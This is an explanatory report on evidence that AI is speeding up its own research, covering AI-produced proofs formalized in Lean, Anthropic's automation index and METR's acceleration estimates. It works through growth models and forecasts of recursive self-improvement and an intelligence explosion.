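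On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how far waves can stay concentrated. The proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says OpenAI's model produced this proof on October 18 and a Lean version was ready the next day. The second result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, was also formalized in Lean within a day. Three specialists, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, agreed to lead the outside check. Formalization no longer has to be the slow part of the work. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took over 20 person-years.

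The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long and remains unpublished. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on November 10. The committee compared the Lean formalization with the problem and published the code, which has about a million lines. Its members say they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

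They didn't have to understand it because they only needed to check the final theorem and the definitions it uses. This is a real example of the benefit Szegedy hopes to get from verifiable superintelligence. The remaining risk is a mistake in the definitions, which five experts could miss.

The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a very important milestone. He notes that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such starting point, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. This is one expert's guess about one problem, but if he is right, the model is much better at carrying out an existing research program than at inventing a new one.

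### The share of AI research that AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the findings on a scale proposed by the research institute Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part; at level 4, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise; and at level 5, it works without people.

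In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work (level 4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none reached level 5.

Having Claude rate Claude's work is a weakness because the rater might give the model too much credit, but a constant bias would not explain the rise since February. A more serious limitation is that the index describes who does the work, not how fast the research goes.

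Suppose that a share s of a laboratory's work now goes k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The laboratory as a whole then works faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and helped with nothing else, the factor would be only 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could also be lower if a laboratory gives Claude many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, because these raise Claude's share even though the laboratory may learn little from them.

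Counts of output can also overstate productivity. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In an extreme case, Urban's agent wrote thousands of lines that its final proof didn't need.

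### Asking people how much faster they work

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a survey of people who use AI. The median participant said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected this gap. A programmer who finishes three tasks in the time of one has probably done the most valuable task first, so the other two add less.

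METR also has experimental evidence that people misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

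Those results probably understate the benefit. Developers who gain the most from AI may refuse to do tasks without it, which leaves the experiment with those who gain less. METR thinks that AI was speeding up developers by late 2025 but that this selection hides the size of the speedup.

The problem affects safety decisions too. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on an internal staff survey when it judged that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that judgement and recommended that the survey use a larger sample, different framing and finer-grained answers. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests of the model.

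### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the finished models improve. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

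The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such a scale and now gain 19, they are improving 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on a small news site, describes how much the result depends on the method.

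| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, adding newer, unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

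The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, so that part of the recent gain is not real. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone who saw only the public models, and not the unreleased ones, could reasonably explain the data as a single jump, with no change in pace before or after it.

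The index also favors tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that this could make its estimate too high, since progress on less well-defined tasks may be slower.

Anthropic's employees gave a far larger figure. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. But the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. If 55 percent of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, the formula above shows that the company as a whole would go twice as fast. The slow part might include waiting for training runs to finish.

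### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled with AI, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

This figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because a new training method can also raise the pace, whoever invents it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration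 in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

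METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

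This is the best field evidence for a working version of loop 4, in which AI helps to design its successors, though people are still part of that loop. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. METR also found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this.

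An intelligence explosion requires more than one doubling of the pace, because link 5 needs each generation of models to raise it again. If Anthropic's models keep gaining 19 points a year instead of 10, they improve faster than before, but at a steady rate. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models fits the pattern link 5 requires, but it is far too small to establish it, since the uncertainty runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

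### Whether better theorem proving sped up AI development

The figures from Anthropic don't show that theorem proving contributed to any of this. METR's 80 percent covers every kind of help from AI, and the automation index classifies tasks by how much of the work Claude does, regardless of the skill required. The figures would be the same whether a model helped with AI research because training on proofs taught it to reason carefully or because it learned to program from ordinary code.

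In the topology project, better general-purpose AI led to better theorem proving, which is the reverse of link 3. Urban had occasionally tried earlier versions of ChatGPT on short papers and found them poor at long formalizations. He started the project after hearing that the new coding agents, which companies had built for writing software, did much better. Hardly anyone uses Megalodon, so the model's training data can have included few proofs written for it. The model relied on skills learned elsewhere, a small library and the checker's error messages. Urban also tried connecting Megalodon to a conventional automatic prover, but this was not very useful.

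AlphaEvolve did shorten Gemini's training, but it relied on automatic tests instead of formal proofs.

A new theorem could speed up AI development directly if it led to faster algorithms. OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis might seem to be an example. The hypothesis concerns a standard problem called 3-SAT, in which a program must decide whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It says that for some fixed δ greater than 0, no algorithm can solve every case in about 2^(δn) steps. If the hypothesis is false, then for every δ, however small, some algorithm needs at most

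C × 2^(δn)

steps, where C depends on δ but not on n. With 1,000 variables and δ = 0.01, the second factor is only 1,024, whereas trying every combination takes about 10³⁰¹ steps. But C could be 10⁵⁰, and the algorithm would then be useless. Dir.bg's report makes the same general point, that a disproof does not automatically provide faster methods for practical tasks. Somebody would have to find an algorithm with a small C, and it would have to solve a problem that actually slows down AI development.

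Mathematics also has a more modest use as a test of new models. OpenAI says it turned to thousands of research problems because its models had outgrown its existing mathematics benchmarks. A developer can use hard problems with checkable proofs to see whether a new model reasons better than the last one, at least about mathematics. That could keep a laboratory from pursuing a bad training method, but OpenAI's release doesn't report that this testing changed how the company trained any model.

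## Growth models and forecasts

An AI system that speeds up AI research creates a positive feedback loop, because each improvement helps to produce further ones. Such a loop can still level off, as in the earlier example where a first gain of 10 points halved each time and the gains never added up to more than 20. In general, if the first gain is g and each gain is a fraction q of the one before, the total is

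g + gq + gq² + … = g / (1 − q)

With q = 0.9 the limit is 100 points, and with q = 0.99 it is 1,000. A loop can therefore multiply the original gain many times even as each new gain shrinks toward zero. The total grows without bound only if q is at least 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model whose outcome depends on a similar quantity, the "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing the number. So METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before isn't enough to determine whether the number is above 1.

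### Three kinds of growth

Many growth models ignore the separate rounds and let capability, A, rise continuously:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A grows. The constant k scales this rate, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback, since doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^p.

- If p is between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed. A keeps rising, but more slowly than an exponential.
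- If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to this case if every generation takes equally long.
- If p is greater than 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

To find that time, collect everything involving A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. Adding up both sides from the start, when A is A₀, until time t gives

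(A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = kt

When p is greater than 1, A^(1−p) shrinks to zero as A grows. A therefore reaches infinity at

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year. With p = 2, the formula gives a singularity after two years.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.8 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 1.98 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
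| 10 years | 12.3 | 148 | Infinite since year 2 |

After one year the three cases are still so close that someone with a noisy measure of capability could easily confuse them. Values of p near 1 are even harder to tell apart, but their forecasts diverge later. After ten years, A reaches about 58 with p at 0.9, 148 with p at 1, and 1,024 with p at 1.1. After twenty years, A is 1,024 with p at 0.9 and infinite with p at 1.1.

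Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same formula as a bound. If a system's speed of improvement is always at least kA^p, with p above 1, its capability reaches infinity no later than t*. They propose that companies estimate p from their own records by measuring the percentage increase in the speed of improvement when capability rises by 1 percent. They also convert limits on power, cooling and data transfer into ceilings on the speed of improvement, any of which could rule out a singularity. The ultimate physical ceilings are very distant. A one-gigawatt data center at room temperature could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second before reaching the minimum energy per bit that physics allows.

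Measuring p can't show whether growth will become singular, however. Suppose the speed of improvement is A² until A reaches 1,000, and 1,000 × A after that. Every measurement before A reaches 1,000 would give p = 2, yet the growth then becomes exponential and A never reaches infinity. Toby Ord makes the general point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that whether growth becomes singular depends on how the loop behaves at every level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. A model with a singularity may still describe part of the rise well.

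### How long each round takes

Ord's main objection to the equation is that it assumes every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, people or AI systems have to design a successor, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

If A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per round, with gains feeding back continuously, it reaches infinity by the end of the first round. If gains feed back only when a round is complete, each round turns A into A + A², and the sequence goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. With six-month rounds, A reaches the last of these figures after two and a half years. This sequence eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite on every date.

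Continuous models can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. For example, dA/dt = A log A gives A = A₀^(e^t). In these models, such growth occurs only in the narrow gap between p = 1 and any higher p, so Ord thinks it would be of minor importance. But when rounds have a fixed length, it occurs under every rule whose gains rise more than proportionally with A.

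He proves that a loop made of separate rounds becomes singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together, are infinite.

If every round takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years, and capability stays finite even if each round multiplies it by 1,000. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's faster case, all the rounds together take 12 months. Capability would then pass any given level before the year is over, even if each round added only one point. This requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough. If they shrank only like the terms of Yampolskiy's sum, to a half, a third and a quarter of six months and so on, the total time would have no limit, and there would be no singularity.

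The halving case soon becomes absurd as a description of AI research. The tenth round would last less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. Within each round, a system would have to think of an improvement, build it and start using it. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects growth to stop short of a singularity.

Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each round raises capability by 10 percent. With two rounds a year, capability rises by 21 percent a year. If the rounds shrink to a minimum of one week, it then rises about 140-fold a year. Growth would be faster than exponential while the rounds were shrinking and exponential once they reached the minimum, until capability approached some other limit. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speedup, which doesn't change the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress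 into each year.

Some loops already have short rounds. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, and Lean can check a proof about as quickly. But these loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains tend to run out if the rest stays the same. The self-modifying Lean agents, for example, made most of their progress in the first two generations.

A prover could reach infinity on one scale, the average number of attempts per failure, without anything dramatic happening. If it solves 90 percent of a set of problems, it fails once in 10 attempts on average. At 99 percent it fails once in 100. At 100 percent it never fails, so the average is infinite, but the prover has only solved every problem in that set. Ord gives a similar warning about METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

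### When only part of the research gets faster

A better prover would directly speed up only the part of AI research that resembles proof, such as checking that a faster routine gives the same output as the old one. There is no good measurement of how large that part is, but suppose it is 20 percent. By the formula applied earlier to Claude's share of Anthropic's research, a prover ten times as fast would make the research as a whole 1.22 times as fast, and an infinitely fast prover would make it 1.25 times as fast. After the first tenfold improvement, further self-improvement by the prover would therefore add very little, however many rounds it went through.

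Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, build the same limit into a growth model. They suppose that training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole. If AI improves only the second process, A can never exceed A₁. With A₁ at 1.25 and A₂ at 5, A starts at 1 and can rise only to 1.25, as in the example of the prover. The result is a "growth spurt", which looks like the start of an explosion and then fades. A single routine can also be close to its own limit. If it already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

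The limit on the speedup rises if AI learns to do more of the work. It is 1.25 times if AI can do 20 percent of the work almost instantly, 2.5 times at 60 percent, and 10 times at 90 percent. Starting from 20 percent, training on proofs would raise the limit only if it made the system better at the other 80 percent, which is link 3 again.

Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration is more likely to begin in fields with easily checked answers, including mathematics, games and software, while messier fields lag behind. This need not stop the self-improvement loop, because AI systems would need to be good at finding better algorithms, but not at law or management. The loop would then depend on how much of AI research is easy to check. Work on making a trained model run more efficiently probably is, because a short test can show whether a change helped. A new network design is harder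 to test, because its advantage may appear only in a large training run.

### Computing power, experiments and training time

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent case that an explosion is possible. Its coauthors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper focuses on software improvements because a laboratory can use a better AI system almost immediately, while better chips take years of construction and manufacturing. It estimates that once AI systems match top researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's current computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers.

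Those researchers would have to share the computers that test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to final training runs. If the number of ideas rises a thousandfold and the computing power for experiments stays the same, either each idea gets a thousandth as much or most ideas go untested. A larger workforce could choose its experiments better, but it couldn't run proportionally more of them.

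How much computing power limits progress depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. A laboratory that tests ideas at 1 percent of full scale can test 100 of them with the computing power of one full training run. If the best idea at small scale is usually the best at full scale, computing power is only a mild limit. If the ranking often changes, experiments have to grow as the largest models do. In that case, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. They consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and more research could improve the extrapolations.

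Better algorithms also substitute for computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can therefore keep making progress. But one study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that improvements in the first stage of training have been equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 2.5 per year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. This suggests that some better algorithms help only with more computing power.

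They illustrate the danger with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 has no effect. Here too, a plausible reply is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

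Time may be a harder constraint than computing power. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose each round takes three months of research and then three months of training. Even infinitely fast researchers would only cut the round from six months to three. More efficient training could shorten the training period, but a laboratory that uses the gain for shorter runs can't also use it for larger models. It could instead keep improving one model after its main training, which takes less time than training a new one. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

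Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace past 2028. Mathematics and programming partly escape this limit, because a model can generate its own attempts and a program can check them. In AI research, the equivalent is to make a change and see whether it helps, which again requires experiments.

Better AI earns more revenue, which can relax some of these limits by buying more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calculation because it works more slowly. The loop also depends on conditions outside the laboratory, such as local opposition to data centers, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

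### Estimates of the returns to research

Suppose AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Progress then accelerates only if growth in the number of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

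If AI systems do the research, making them twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many of them. L is then equal to computing power, C, multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, so the percentage growth rate rises. If the values are swapped, r is about 0.67 and p is 0.8, so the percentage growth rate falls.

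Ord notes that this models a labor explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows rapidly but no individual researcher becomes more intelligent. He therefore treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence.

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, which gives r = 1, on the border. Other estimates of efficiency growth that they list would change r substantially. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.8 when efficiency grows 2.5 times per year and 2.1 when it grows 10 times.

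Chan and colleagues rely on a study of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge substantial uncertainty in r. One reason for caution is that the number of researchers and the supply of chips have grown together. If the growth in chips caused part of the past progress, adding automated researchers without adding chips would accomplish less than these estimates imply.

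### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Full automation hasn't happened, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present, partial loop could sustain an acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation follows one extra point on the index around the loop:

1. The extra point raises research effort by x percent.
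2. Each extra 1 percent of research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by r percent.
3. Each extra 1 percent of efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

The original point therefore leads to another 0.065 × r × x points. With r = 1, this is at least one point only if x is about 15 or more.

To estimate x, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available in February 2025, when the benefit of AI was not clearly above zero. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, one point leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. The loop would eventually turn one point into more than two but would not sustain an acceleration.

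This conclusion depends heavily on r:

| Return to research, r | Increase in research effort needed per point | Is 9 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | No |
| 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 1.2 | 13% | No |
| 1.9 | 8% | Yes |

The loop would already be strong enough at the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, but 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point. Research also needs computing power, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't multiply research effort by four.

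On the other hand, 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. A figure that climbed steadily from 3 to 15 percent would have the same average and would have just reached the threshold for r = 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose". They see several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The loop is probably still below the threshold, and the available data do not seem good enough to show reliably when it crosses.

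### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are hard to compare because people define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which is very unlikely given Ord's argument about generation times. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less, which could happen even if every round of self-improvement took at least a week.

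Chan and colleagues give no date for an explosion. They report that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they say the possibility of even full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously. The extrapolations assume that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep growing as it has recently, and that success on test tasks carries over to real research. An explosion would also require r to stay above 1 and the limits on computing power, data and training time to be loose enough. Several of these researchers work at companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack but may also incline them to expect their own projects to succeed.

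In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance at 60 percent that by the end of 2028 an AI system will exist that could build its own successor without help. The forecast is about what a system can do and doesn't cover how much better the successor would be. If each successor were only slightly better and took six months to build, Clark could be right and progress could still remain steady.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, expects events to move faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 forecast update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That leaves time for only two more six-month rounds by the end of 2027. For the forecast to come true, rounds would have to become much shorter very soon, or each would have to bring a far larger gain than recent ones.

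Participants in an earlier survey, a METR pilot study from August 2025, were much more skeptical. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 8 percent. A threefold acceleration is well short of the tenfold one that Chan and colleagues describe. But the participants answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed, including the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say now.

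AI companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. The spending figures would help show whether r is above or below 1. Ord suggests governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.
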